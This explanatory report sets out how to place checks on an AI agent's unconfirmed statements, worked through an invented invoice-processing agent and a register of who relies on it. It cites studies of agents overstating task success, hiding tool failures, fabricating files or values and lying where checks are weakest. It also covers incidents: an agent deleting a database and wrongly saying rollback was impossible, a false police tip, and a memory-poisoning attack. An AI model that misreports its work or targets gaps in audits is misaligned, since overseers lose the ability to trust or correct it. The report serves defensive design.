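# Trust boundaries around an AI agent's unverified outputs

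## What a trust boundary is and why an agent's statements need one

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system, and reports on what it did. Many of the outputs it produces as it works are assertions, such as "the file is in place", "the tests pass" or "the customer is due a refund". People and programs often act on these assertions before anyone has checked them. A trust boundary determines whether each such action may proceed based on the agent's assertion alone or must wait for better evidence.

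A company might use an agent to process its supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice from a mailbox, compares it with the purchase order, checks whether the goods arrived, and fills in a status field in the accounting system. If everything matches, it calls a payment tool. In the evening, it writes a summary for the accounts clerk.

### The basic terms

A *statement* is anything the agent outputs that a person or program could take as true. The clerk's summary contains many statements, and the field "goods received: yes" is also one. Arguments to tools count too, though they look like commands. A call to pay €4,180 into an account implies that the company owes the account holder that sum.

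A *relying party* is the person, program, institution or other agent that acts on a statement. The term comes from digital security. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary is an entity that relies on someone's credentials to process a transaction or grant access. In the invoice example, the relying parties include the program that releases money when the status field reads "approved" and the supplier who gets a payment notice and ships the next order.

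Security engineers used trust boundaries long before AI agents existed. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes one as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, and warns that engineers may need to validate or block the data that crosses it. For an agent's output, a *trust boundary* is a point in a system beyond which no person or program may act on a statement until a specified condition is met. For example, the payment service does not pay an invoice until the warehouse's own record shows a delivery.

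In Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, the security author Adam Shostack reports that learners got stuck on what "trust" meant. He now writes plain "boundary" for the location, the policy that should hold there and the technical system that enforces it. This report keeps the older term, but his division is useful. An instruction in the agent's prompt to check deliveries before paying is not a boundary, because it is a policy with no system to enforce it.

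*Independent confirmation* of an agent's statement is evidence that the agent did not produce or select and could not alter. A dock worker's scan of the pallet qualifies if the agent cannot write to the scan database. A delivery note that the agent attached to its report does not qualify, even if it is genuine, because the agent selected it and it may belong to last month's order.

The boundary has to run inside the company's own systems, because the agent works there with valid credentials. Microsoft lists "We assume that all authenticated users have benign intent" among the assumptions engineers should test, but with an agent, even benign intent would not be enough.

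### Error, unsupported claim and lie

Suppose the field reads "goods received: yes" but the goods never came. The agent may have misread a delivery note, which is an honest error. It may have queried the warehouse system, got an empty reply and filled in "yes", which is a guess that goes beyond its evidence, even though the same guess could have been true. Or it may have had the record of non-delivery in its context and written "yes" to get the invoice off its list, which is a lie.

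Auditors make a similar distinction. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 240* (2018), an Irish version of the international auditing standard on fraud, a misstatement in a company's accounts comes from fraud if the underlying action was intentional and from error if it was not. Willoughby writes in *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* that an auditor may be more likely to miss a fraud than an error, because the people behind it may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or collude.

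The company loses the same money whether the agent misread, guessed or lied, and the payment service can prevent the loss in all three cases by holding the payment if it finds no warehouse scan. This check works without establishing the agent's motives, which are hard to determine. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents at everyday tasks such as email and shopping, classifies a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the actions or the outcome, regardless of intent.

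The cause of a false statement matters when someone decides where to put the checks. Honest errors tend to increase with difficulty, so smudged scans and unusual currencies will produce more of them, and a company can estimate their rate from a sample. Unsupported claims are concentrated where evidence goes missing without an obvious sign. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to call a tool that always returned something unusable, then asked for the value the tool should have supplied. When the tool's reply carried an error status, the model never gave a dishonest answer under their standard prompt. When the reply carried the status "ok" but the value was blacked out, so the model had to infer the failure, 45.3% of answers were dishonest by their definition, which covers invented values, garbage passed on as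 an answer, and false excuses.

Agents should lie more when they have something to gain and an opportunity to lie, but here the evidence is more mixed. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two versions of each task matched except that one added pressure, a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflict of goals. In the versions with these inducements, the average deception rate was 87.01% in long-running work, 51.34% in tool use and 37.28% in coding. The authors suggest that coding had the lowest rate because executable tests expose false claims. That is plausible, but tests alone don't explain the rates, since Claude Opus 5 deceived in 64.35% of the coding tasks and only 36.04% of the tool-use tasks.

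A designer can still assume the worst case, which is that the agent is a *strategic liar*. Such an agent chooses when to lie, so it lies where checks are weakest and it gains the most. If the company confirms only invoices above €1,000, and those make up half of all invoices, it will catch about half of the errors that are spread evenly across all invoices, but none of the lies of an agent that keeps its false invoices at €990.

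An agent can also deceive without saying anything false. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the job conflict, found that misdirection was more common than explicit false claims and that most of the deception relied on true facts. Among its agents built on open-weight models, 41 of 140 made an explicit false claim. The invoice agent could truthfully report that price and quantity match the purchase order but omit that nothing has arrived. A check that tests whether each sentence is true would accept this report, but the payment service in the example would not, because its condition specifies the fact it needs and doesn't rely on the agent to mention it.

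### What coding agents' work reports contain

The most detailed evidence on ordinary, unprovoked reporting comes from software development. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) studied what agents told developers about finished work. Its transcripts come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had opted into session logging. Joachim Baumann and colleagues collected the dataset, which over-represents early adopters.

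*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 moments in 20,574 real sessions when a developer pushed back. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported the status of its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of pushback fell.

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these annotations and kept the 395 claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded were wrong or unsupported. They could not tell from the records what had happened with 56 of these claims, and they sorted the other 339 into eleven types under four headings.

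| Kind of unfaithful claim | Claims | Share of 339 | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", with two input controls on the page untouched |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | A report of 14 pending to-do files in a directory that held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A guess about the cause of silent audio, given as established |
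| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix reported as part of a code change that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Some claims fall under two headings, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Within the largest group, there were 110 claims in which an agent said incomplete work was complete, 71 in which it promised behaviour under conditions the code did not handle, and 56 in which it treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test on a mock-up, as proof that the real thing worked.

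In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update an existing pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The developer noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real but came from the previous version, and the new build had not started.

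Bad reports like these are hard to spot by looking for a lack of substance. The edits were genuine, the tests passed and the service was healthy, but this evidence was about something other than what the report claimed. Checks at a trust boundary therefore have to establish whether the evidence concerns this branch and this version or, for the invoice agent, this delivery.

The study does not establish intent. An agent's admission that a claim was wrong does not show whether the agent could see the contrary information when it made the claim, and the admission is also unverified.

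Challenged claims cannot show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues also drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 eligible reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of these (37.24%) and more than one in 100. Annotators called a claim unfaithful only if they found counterevidence or the claim clearly went beyond the records; the lack of a test was not enough. The sample came from public, early-adopter projects, so the figure may not carry over to company codebases. It also counts reports rather than claims, and a report that miscounts to-do files counts as much as one that claims a fix that never reached production.

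The authors then built FaithDetector, which gives the model GPT-6 Astra the report, the record of everything the agent did beforehand, and guidance drawn from the taxonomy. In a test on 2,356 claims, it flagged 86.98% of the unfaithful ones (its recall), and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful (its precision). With only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the same model had a recall of 59.71% and a precision of 78.75%. The published rates imply that roughly a fifth of the claims were unfaithful and that the detector missed about 60 of them. This is good for a tool that helps a reviewer, but it would be too little if the detector were the only check on a report before a bank transfer. The recall was also measured on agents that had no known reason to evade this detector, and the authors warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to get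 past it.

### Agents that conceal failure

Real sessions show what happens in practice but leave the agent's situation uncontrolled. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took the opposite route and built 200 tasks in which something was broken. The title borrows from management research, where upward deception means that a subordinate hides trouble from a superior. Their definition is a small inequality:

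Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, τ is the full record of what the agent did, and R is its final report. The function Φ is 1 if its input shows that the goal was achieved and 0 if not. The inequality holds only when the report shows success and the record shows failure, regardless of the agent's intent.

The users in these tasks gave harmless instructions, and nobody encouraged the agent to lie. Averaged over eleven widely used models, the results were poor:

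- With the file-reading tool disabled, agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases.
- When the file opened but lacked the information, the figure was 76.36%.
- When the right file would not open and a similar one lay beside it, agents answered from the wrong file without disclosing the switch in 53.64%.
- When the task was to download a document that did not exist, agents wrote a fake one to disk in 45%.

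For that last figure, the authors counted an agent as honest if it left any hint that the file was synthetic. Some logs clearly show the gap between what an agent found and what it reported. In one, the agent's search for a drug dose ended in "Dose found: None", but its answer gave a specific dose. That is hard to describe as an honest error, though we can't tell from the log whether the agent lied or guessed out of a habit of always answering.

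A program that checks whether the requested file exists would find a fake file with the right name and mark the task as passed. This is why independent confirmation at a trust boundary excludes evidence that the agent produced.

Rigid answer formats increased unreported failures. When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, one DeepSeek model's rate of unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, and two other models also improved. An invoice field that offers only "approved" and "rejected" can cause the same problem because it has no value for "could not check". Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before it answered. In Guo and colleagues' tests, plain instructions not to guess and to report anomalies were less effective, leaving between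 25% and 50% of cases deceptive across three models.

On some tests, newer models can do far better. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues puts agents under pressures such as a broken file or an order from a supposed superior. Claude Opus 5 made no deceptive reports in the 472 runs that the AI judge could decide, while GPT-6 Astra made 7 in 405 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 114 in 459. But the old pattern persists. One agent was asked to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. It wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. It got a higher score for task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

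Xu and colleagues got quite different results for the same Claude Opus 5. Even without inducement, it deceived in 9.27% of tool-use tasks, 20.37% of coding tasks and 58.29% of long-running tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at or below 2.2% in all three, yet Zhang and colleagues measured 14.98% for it. The two benchmarks therefore rank these models in opposite order. They use different tasks, definitions and AI judges, and nobody has shown which of these explains the gap. A company that picked its agent by an honesty score would have little idea how often the agent would deceive it when handling its invoices.

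### Caught in time, or limited in harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a version that also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". For an agent's statements, the central claim can be that, for every false statement, either a check catches it before anything depends on it or the harm it can do is small. In the invoice example, payments above €500 wait for the warehouse scan, and smaller ones go out based on the agent's statement alone.

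The argument doesn't require showing that the agent is honest or telling its lies from its mistakes. Honesty would be hard to show, since the measured deception rate of one model, Claude Opus 5, ranges from zero in one benchmark to 83% in another's long-running tasks with an inducement. The argument also depends less on which model is used than a claim about the agent's character would. If the vendor replaces the model, last month's honesty tests lose much of their value, but the warehouse scan works as before.

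Making an agent more honest doesn't remove the need for a boundary, because the company has to decide today which payments it can leave unguarded, and better honesty doesn't tell it which ones. A more honest agent would still save time, since checks would stop fewer false statements and people would have fewer to sort out. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded machine time.

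Because the argument doesn't rely on the agent being honest, it has to show several additional things. It needs a complete list of the parties who rely on the agent's statements, because a false statement can do unlimited harm through a reader nobody thought of, such as a supplier who ships goods because of a payment notice. It also has to follow statements as they move, since a guess copied from the agent's summary into a ledger no longer looks like a guess. Information-flow models are designed to do this by tracking where data came from. On the first branch, the check must run before the action, use evidence the agent can't reach, and work on the cases a strategic liar would choose, which an average catch rate doesn't measure.

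For the second branch, the limit has to be set in the payment service, where the agent cannot raise it, and it has to cover the total paid as well as each single payment. Forty false invoices a day at €500 each come to €20,000, so if the clerk reviews small payments only on Fridays, the company can lose €100,000 before anyone notices.

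## Listing everything that relies on the agent's word

A payment limit doesn't protect a supplier who ships goods because of a false payment notice, so the company also has to know who relies on the agent. A *reliance register* lists every place where a person, program or institution depends on the agent's word, with the rule that applies there. The company records the facts about each place before choosing a rule, because a sensible rule for a payment notice, for example, depends on who reads it and what they do next.

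The invoice agent is the worked example, and all its figures, here and later, are invented. The agent makes about 1,000 payments a week, worth €1.2 million in total. It cannot edit suppliers' bank details, but it can ask a clerk to change them. Every Friday it reports that the accounts are reconciled, meaning that the payments in the company's ledger match those on the bank statement.

### Drawing the flows

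Threat modelling means working out from a system's design how someone could misuse it. Engineers usually begin with a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores, and arrows for the data that moves between them. They draw trust boundaries as dashed lines across the arrows, then ask what could go wrong at each crossing.

A conventional diagram of invoice processing draws the trust boundary where a supplier's email enters the system. A program checks the email, and whatever the program writes afterwards counts as the company's own data. That is reasonable for ordinary code, which engineers can read and test line by line, but much less reasonable for an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating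 system treats the programs it runs. When an agent processes the invoices, that untrusted component is inside the boundary, so engineers need to treat each of its outputs with the suspicion they used to reserve for the supplier's email.

The usual checklists don't quite fit this arrangement. STRIDE, a common one, covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Suppose the agent writes "goods received: yes" when nothing has arrived. This isn't spoofing, since the agent writes under its own name, or tampering, since the company authorised it to fill in that field. For each outgoing arrow, the analyst also has to ask what happens if the content is false.

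The arrows also have to extend past the agent's tools to the people who read its results. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places its controls at the *action boundary*, the set of interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. A *reference monitor*, a component that permits or rejects each action according to a policy, can stop a forbidden payment there, but not a finance director who reads the Friday report and closes the week's books with her own login. The paper leaves deception within models outside its scope, but a register has to include the director because she relies on the report.

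### From arrows to rows

A team can build the register in five steps:

1. List everywhere the agent can write: tool arguments, status fields, files, messages, memory and text on a screen. Take this from its permissions, because a description of its task will leave things out.
2. Follow each output to whoever or whatever reads it, and then to the readers of anything they produce from it. Stop where evidence that the agent could not touch replaces the statement.
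3. Work backwards from the actions that matter, such as moving money, deleting data, widening access or making a promise to an outsider. Ask what set off each one. This finds readers whom nobody drew.
4. Write a row for each use of a statement. Record the statement, the relying party, what they do because of it, the worst result if it is false, who could contradict it and how soon.
5. Repeat the exercise when the agent gets a new tool or someone starts using its output for a new purpose.

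Some evidence supports the advice to start from permissions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. Of the reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, including to system files and users' personal documents. A list based on the project alone would have missed these cases.

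One statement can need several rows. If the payment service and the stock planner both read "goods received: yes", a false value leads to a mistaken payment in one case and a stopped production line in the other. Different people would notice each problem. To find out whether someone relies on a statement, the team can ask what that person would do differently without it. A manager who reads the summary carefully but would act the same without it doesn't need a row.

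The entry for who could contradict a statement should name a particular record or person and note whether anyone consults them, because a warehouse log that nobody opens won't stop a payment. The delay determines the *exposure*, the loss that false statements can cause before one of them is caught. Suppose a supplier bills €10,000 a week and chases late payments after four weeks. If a false bank-details request diverts its money, the company loses €40,000 before the supplier complains, and a fraudster who redirects payments to ten such suppliers at once gets €400,000.

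Noticing harm quickly helps less when the harm is permanent. Where the reports studied by Zhong and colleagues gave the relevant information, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but 40% of the losses were wholly or partly unrecoverable. The 83% is probably too high an estimate for agents in general, since people seldom report damage they haven't noticed.

### Reliance that is easy to miss

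When the invoice agent sets a flag to "batch complete", a nightly job archives the day's emails. A team that lists only human readers will miss this job, because no person reads the flag. Agents often report unfinished work as done, and if this one skipped 30 invoices, the job hides them by archiving their emails.

The agent also reads its own output. A long task may run over several sessions, each starting from a progress note the agent wrote in the previous one. If the note contains "delivery query with supplier resolved", the agent can't tell in the next session whether it checked the warehouse or guessed. Notes also omit information. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's context, which can happen when software shortens a long session to make room.

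Memory causes the same trouble for longer, because an agent can use a stored entry in later, unrelated tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which instructions hidden in a document or web page ended up in the app's "Memories" feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. An agent's own mistake can persist in the same way. If the invoice agent stores "this supplier's scans are always late, so ignore missing ones", it may pay for goods that never arrived in any later session.

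Approval requests deserve a row because the person who decides often relies on the agent's description. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a routine build command on a project with a malicious component. The user approves the harmless-looking command, and a hidden script reads a private key and changes the user's settings. Neither the user nor the agent knows about the script. When the agent writes the description itself, it can also leave out something it knows, such as a missing delivery.

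An agent's requests for access contain claims. "I need to edit supplier records to clear the backlog" implies that there is a backlog and that no narrower permission would be enough. Coding tools often make such requests on the agent's behalf. When a command fails inside a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, some tools offer to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

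An agent's account of what went wrong is unreliable, though people tend to ask for it because the agent was there and answers in seconds. Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, the study classified it as carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, apologising in 21% and lying in 11%. One agent claimed "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A full transcript is better evidence than the agent's summary, but it mixes tool replies, which the system recorded, with explanations that the agent wrote. In a letter to Anthropic about other incidents in 2026, US Rep. Casar's office pressed the company on what evidence it had apart from transcripts.

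Messages to outsiders are perhaps the easiest to miss, because the company's diagram tends to end at its mail server. The recipient can't check the warehouse log and may not know that a machine wrote the message.

### The invoice agent's register

Here is a first version of the register for the invoice agent, before anyone has chosen the rules. All the figures are invented.

| Statement | Relying party | What they do because of it | Worst result if false | Who could contradict it, and how soon |
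|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goods received: yes" | Payment service | Pays the invoice | Up to €60,000 for goods that never came | Warehouse scans, within seconds |
| "This supplier has new bank details" | Clerk who keeps supplier records | Changes the account number | A fraudster gets every later payment, at €10,000 a week | The supplier: the same day if the clerk phones a known number, otherwise about four weeks |
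| "Batch complete" | Nightly archive job | Removes the day's emails from the inbox | Unread invoices disappear from view and suppliers stop deliveries | A count of emails against ledger entries, the same night |
| "Delivery query resolved" in a progress note | The agent's next session | Skips the delivery check | One guess leads to weeks of false payments | Warehouse scans, but only if the session looks again |
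| "Matches order and delivery" in an approval request | Finance manager | Approves a payment above €10,000 | €60,000 lost, with a manager's approval on record | The order and the scans, in about five minutes |
| "I need to edit supplier records" | IT administrator | Grants the permission | The agent can redirect any supplier's money without the clerk | The task list and current permissions, within an hour |
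| "Accounts reconciled" | Finance director | Closes the week without comparing the records | Errors in €1.2 million of payments go unnoticed until the yearly audit | The bank statement, the next morning |
| "We have paid your invoice" | Supplier | Ships the next order | The supplier loses the goods or stops trading with the company | The supplier's bank, in one to three days |

The reconciliation row is the most awkward because the director has good evidence, a bank statement that arrives every morning, but doesn't open it because she relies on the agent's report. A false report therefore misleads her about one week and also removes the comparison that would have exposed other false statements, such as a notice of a payment that the ledger records but the bank never made. Even that comparison wouldn't catch a payment for missing goods or to a fraudster's account, because such a payment appears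 in both the ledger and the bank statement.

The progress note looks harmless by comparison because no money moves when the agent writes it. The team sees its worst result only by following the arrow into the next session and from there to the payment service. If they had stopped at the first reader, they would probably have called it an internal note and left it off the list.

### The Replit database

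In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (AI Incident Database, 2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

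The deletion was a permissions problem, but the agent's later claim about recovery belongs in a register of what relies on its word. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said it was impossible in this case to do a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, but he tried it and it worked.

The agent said nobody could restore the data, and Lemkin relied on that statement. At worst, he could have abandoned records that still existed, or overwritten them as he rebuilt the database. He could have checked the claim by attempting the restore. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that reversed database changes. The guide referred to the development environment, so it wouldn't have settled the question for a live database, but it was a good reason to try. No rule required anyone to try the restore before treating the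 data as lost. Lemkin later told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's word.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. These changes should make such a deletion less likely and recovery easier. But as announced, they don't stop a user from believing an agent that wrongly says recovery is impossible.

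The popular explanation of the incident also relies on the agent's word. Fortune reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking" after its queries returned empty results. The same agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

The invoice agent's register has a similar gap. If a payment goes to the wrong account and the agent reports that the bank can't recall it, the clerk may not phone the bank while a recall is still possible. The register needs a ninth row that lists the clerk as the relying party and the bank as the party that could contradict the agent within minutes.

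### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that one of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in and submitted the site's form.

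In a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic's Claude model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that the website gave no description of a perpetrator. In Anthropic's view, the model seemed only to be producing example content, but the police could not tell that from a form.

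The agent's statement here was an eyewitness sighting, and the party relying on it was a police department that had no part in the test. Anthropic had no check between the model and the form. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A stricter instruction might not have been enough. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes a related test in which Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but submitted several because it expected another confirmation page.

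The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the centre that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department credited its safeguards with limiting the impact. But a spam filter doesn't test whether a sighting took place, and this tip had blank name and contact fields. A false tip with a plausible name and phone number might have got through. The vetting staff never saw this tip, so we can't tell whether they would have caught it.

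Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) counts this among cases with minimal real-world impact. That is fair as a description of what happened, but a register has to record the worst possible result, which in a murder case could be detectives pursuing an innocent person. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so how often its models do such things is unknown.

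The police had a filter and a vetting team, but a small supplier who receives a false payment notice can only check it against its bank balance, and may ship the goods before doing so. For that row, the company needs its own check before the notice goes out.

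## Deciding which actions may rest on an unconfirmed statement

Each row of the register needs a rule for acting on the agent's statement. The relying party may act immediately, act immediately and have a sample of statements checked afterwards, or wait for independent confirmation. The choice depends on how much harm a false statement could cause, how long it would go undetected, whether the action is reversible, and how much time or money a check takes.

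Auditors make a similar choice because they seldom have time to examine every transaction. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, lets them accept some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much compared with the harm from a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, they have to examine all the data.

### When a check is worth its cost

In the invoice example, payments under €500 go out on the agent's statement alone. Many are for items such as stationery or spare parts, which go straight to the person who ordered them and never pass the warehouse scanner. To confirm such a delivery, a clerk has to ask the buyer, which costs about €4 in working time.

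Let p be the probability that the statement is false, L the loss if the company acts on a false one, and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the company loses p × L on average. With a check that catches every false statement, it spends c and loses nothing. The check is therefore worth making when

p × L > c

With c = €4 and L = €500, asking is worthwhile only if p exceeds 4/500, or 0.8%. If 0.5% of the agent's delivery statements are false, an unchecked payment costs the company €2.50 on average, so it saves €1.50 by not asking. For a payment of €10,000, the break-even point drops to 0.04%, and a test of ordinary size can't show that the agent's error rate is below that.

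Real checks miss some false statements. If the clerk catches 80% of them, a check reduces the expected loss by 0.8 × p × L, and the break-even value of p for the €500 payment rises from 0.8% to 1%.

L depends on how long the error goes undiscovered, since a false bank-details request costs more each week until the supplier complains. It also depends on whether the action can be reversed, because the company doesn't lose money it can get back. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a standard for agents' tools under which an action is fully reversible only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Few actions meet this standard. A payment doesn't, because the bank has to cooperate and the supplier may have spent the money. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial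 Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) also lists moving funds as irreversible, but rates a hold on a payment as partially reversible.

### Why an average fails against a strategic liar

The p in this rule is an average. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, calculate a deception rate for each model and task condition. That rate depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. It can be a fair guide to honest errors if the company's invoices resemble the test cases.

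An agent that lies strategically chooses which statements to falsify after seeing where the checks are. Suppose it makes 1,000 delivery statements a week and five are lies. All five could concern small invoices from one supplier. If that supplier sends five invoices a week, p is 100% for its invoices and 0.5% overall. Measuring p for smaller groups of invoices doesn't solve the problem, because the figures describe the agent's behavior under the old checks, and it can lie about different invoices once the checks change.

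Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began analysing how to verify arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which now includes auditing. In these models, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who breaks the rules only when they expect to gain from it.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a simple case, ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare f. One who doesn't pays the fine b if inspected, which happens with probability q. The two options cost the same on average when q = f/b, so with a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors need to check 5% of passengers. This rate depends on how much a cheat stands to gain and lose, not on the share of passengers who cheated last year.

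Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this reasoning to claims of different sizes. Their "agents" are claimants, such as people applying for benefits. Someone who falsely claims category k can expect to gain

pay(k) − q(k) × pen(k)

where pay(k) is the payment, q(k) the chance of an audit and pen(k) the penalty. Everyone who lies picks a category where this gain is highest. Take false claims of €100, €300 and €500, each with a penalty of €1,000. If auditors check 25% of claims in every category, the expected gains are −€150, €50 and €250, so every liar claims €500. If they check 5%, 25% and 45% instead, a lie gains €50 in each category. When claims are spread evenly, both policies need the same number of audits, but the second leaves liars a fifth as much to gain.

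It is less clear that audits would deter an AI agent. A company can't fine it, and nobody knows whether a deployed agent would change its behaviour to avoid being replaced. In simulations described in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a strict penalty reduced the share of failed audits to 17%, and a few random spot-checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits did. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters set the rewards and penalties themselves.

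Developers can make a penalty effective during training, because it changes the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained models on programming and number puzzles where a weak test let some cheating through, and had a limited budget for stricter checks. They gave priority to auditing the groups of attempts with the fewest passes, since a pass there earns the most reward relative to the rest of the group. This reduced cheating to near zero, but random audits with the same penalty and budget did not. The result supports putting more checks where a lie would earn the most reward.

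### A limit that does not depend on honesty

The company can also limit what lies cost, however often the agent tells them. Let a be the largest payment that can go out without confirmation, r the most such payments allowed in a day, and T the number of days until someone catches a false one and stops the rest. Then

exposure ≤ a × r × T

The formula gives the earlier figure of €100,000 for a cap of €500 per payment, 40 payments a day and a review every five working days. That figure holds even if every statement is false. Hsu and colleagues want caps on transaction size and rate, among other controls, built into an agent's tools.

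The payment service can enforce the first two limits, but T is harder to guarantee. A supplier will eventually complain if its money goes to a fraudster, but it has no reason to complain if it is paid for goods it never sent. Without audits, such false payments could continue until the yearly accounts.

The IAEA, the international nuclear watchdog, plans around a similar delay, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. It estimates 7–10 days for plutonium metal and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium, so it needs to detect diverted plutonium metal sooner. The company could base its own deadline on how long a bank can usually recall a payment.

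### What random audits catch

Suppose the payment service selects 5% of small payments at random after they go out, and a clerk asks each buyer whether the goods arrived. With about 150 small payments a week, this costs around €30, compared with €600 to check them all. Each false payment has a 95% chance of escaping selection, so if the agent makes k of them, the chance of auditing at least one is

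1 − 0.95^k

The table shows how this chance grows, assuming each false payment is for nearly €500.

| False payments made | Money gone | Chance of a catch if clerks recognise every false payment | Chance if they recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €2,500 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 | €10,000 | 64% | 56% |
| 59 | €29,500 | 95% | 91% |
| 74 | €37,000 | 98% | 95% |

On average, the first false payment that the clerk audits is the 20th. By then all 20 have gone out, and the company could lose up to €10,000. But in more than a third of cases the clerk audits none of the first 20, and a company that wants a 95% chance of catching one must be able to bear a loss of €29,500.

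The last column allows for clerks who audit a false payment but don't recognise it, perhaps because the buyer confuses it with an earlier order. The PCAOB warns that auditors can fail to recognise a misstatement even if they examine every item. If clerks recognise 80% of false payments, the effective audit rate drops from 5% to 4%. The average exposure rises to €12,500, and the 95% figure to €37,000. These figures assume that the misses are random. If clerks never recognise a false invoice for consulting work, more audits won't catch an agent that sticks to consulting invoices.

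Waiting for answers can expose the company to larger losses than a low audit rate does. If the clerk gets an answer two working days after selecting a payment, an agent working at the daily cap can make another 80 false payments in the meantime, worth up to €40,000. If clerks recognise every false payment, this delay raises the average exposure from €10,000 to €50,000. Doubling the audit rate to 10% would reduce it by €5,000, while getting answers in one day would reduce it by €20,000. The company should therefore pay for faster answers before it pays for more audits.

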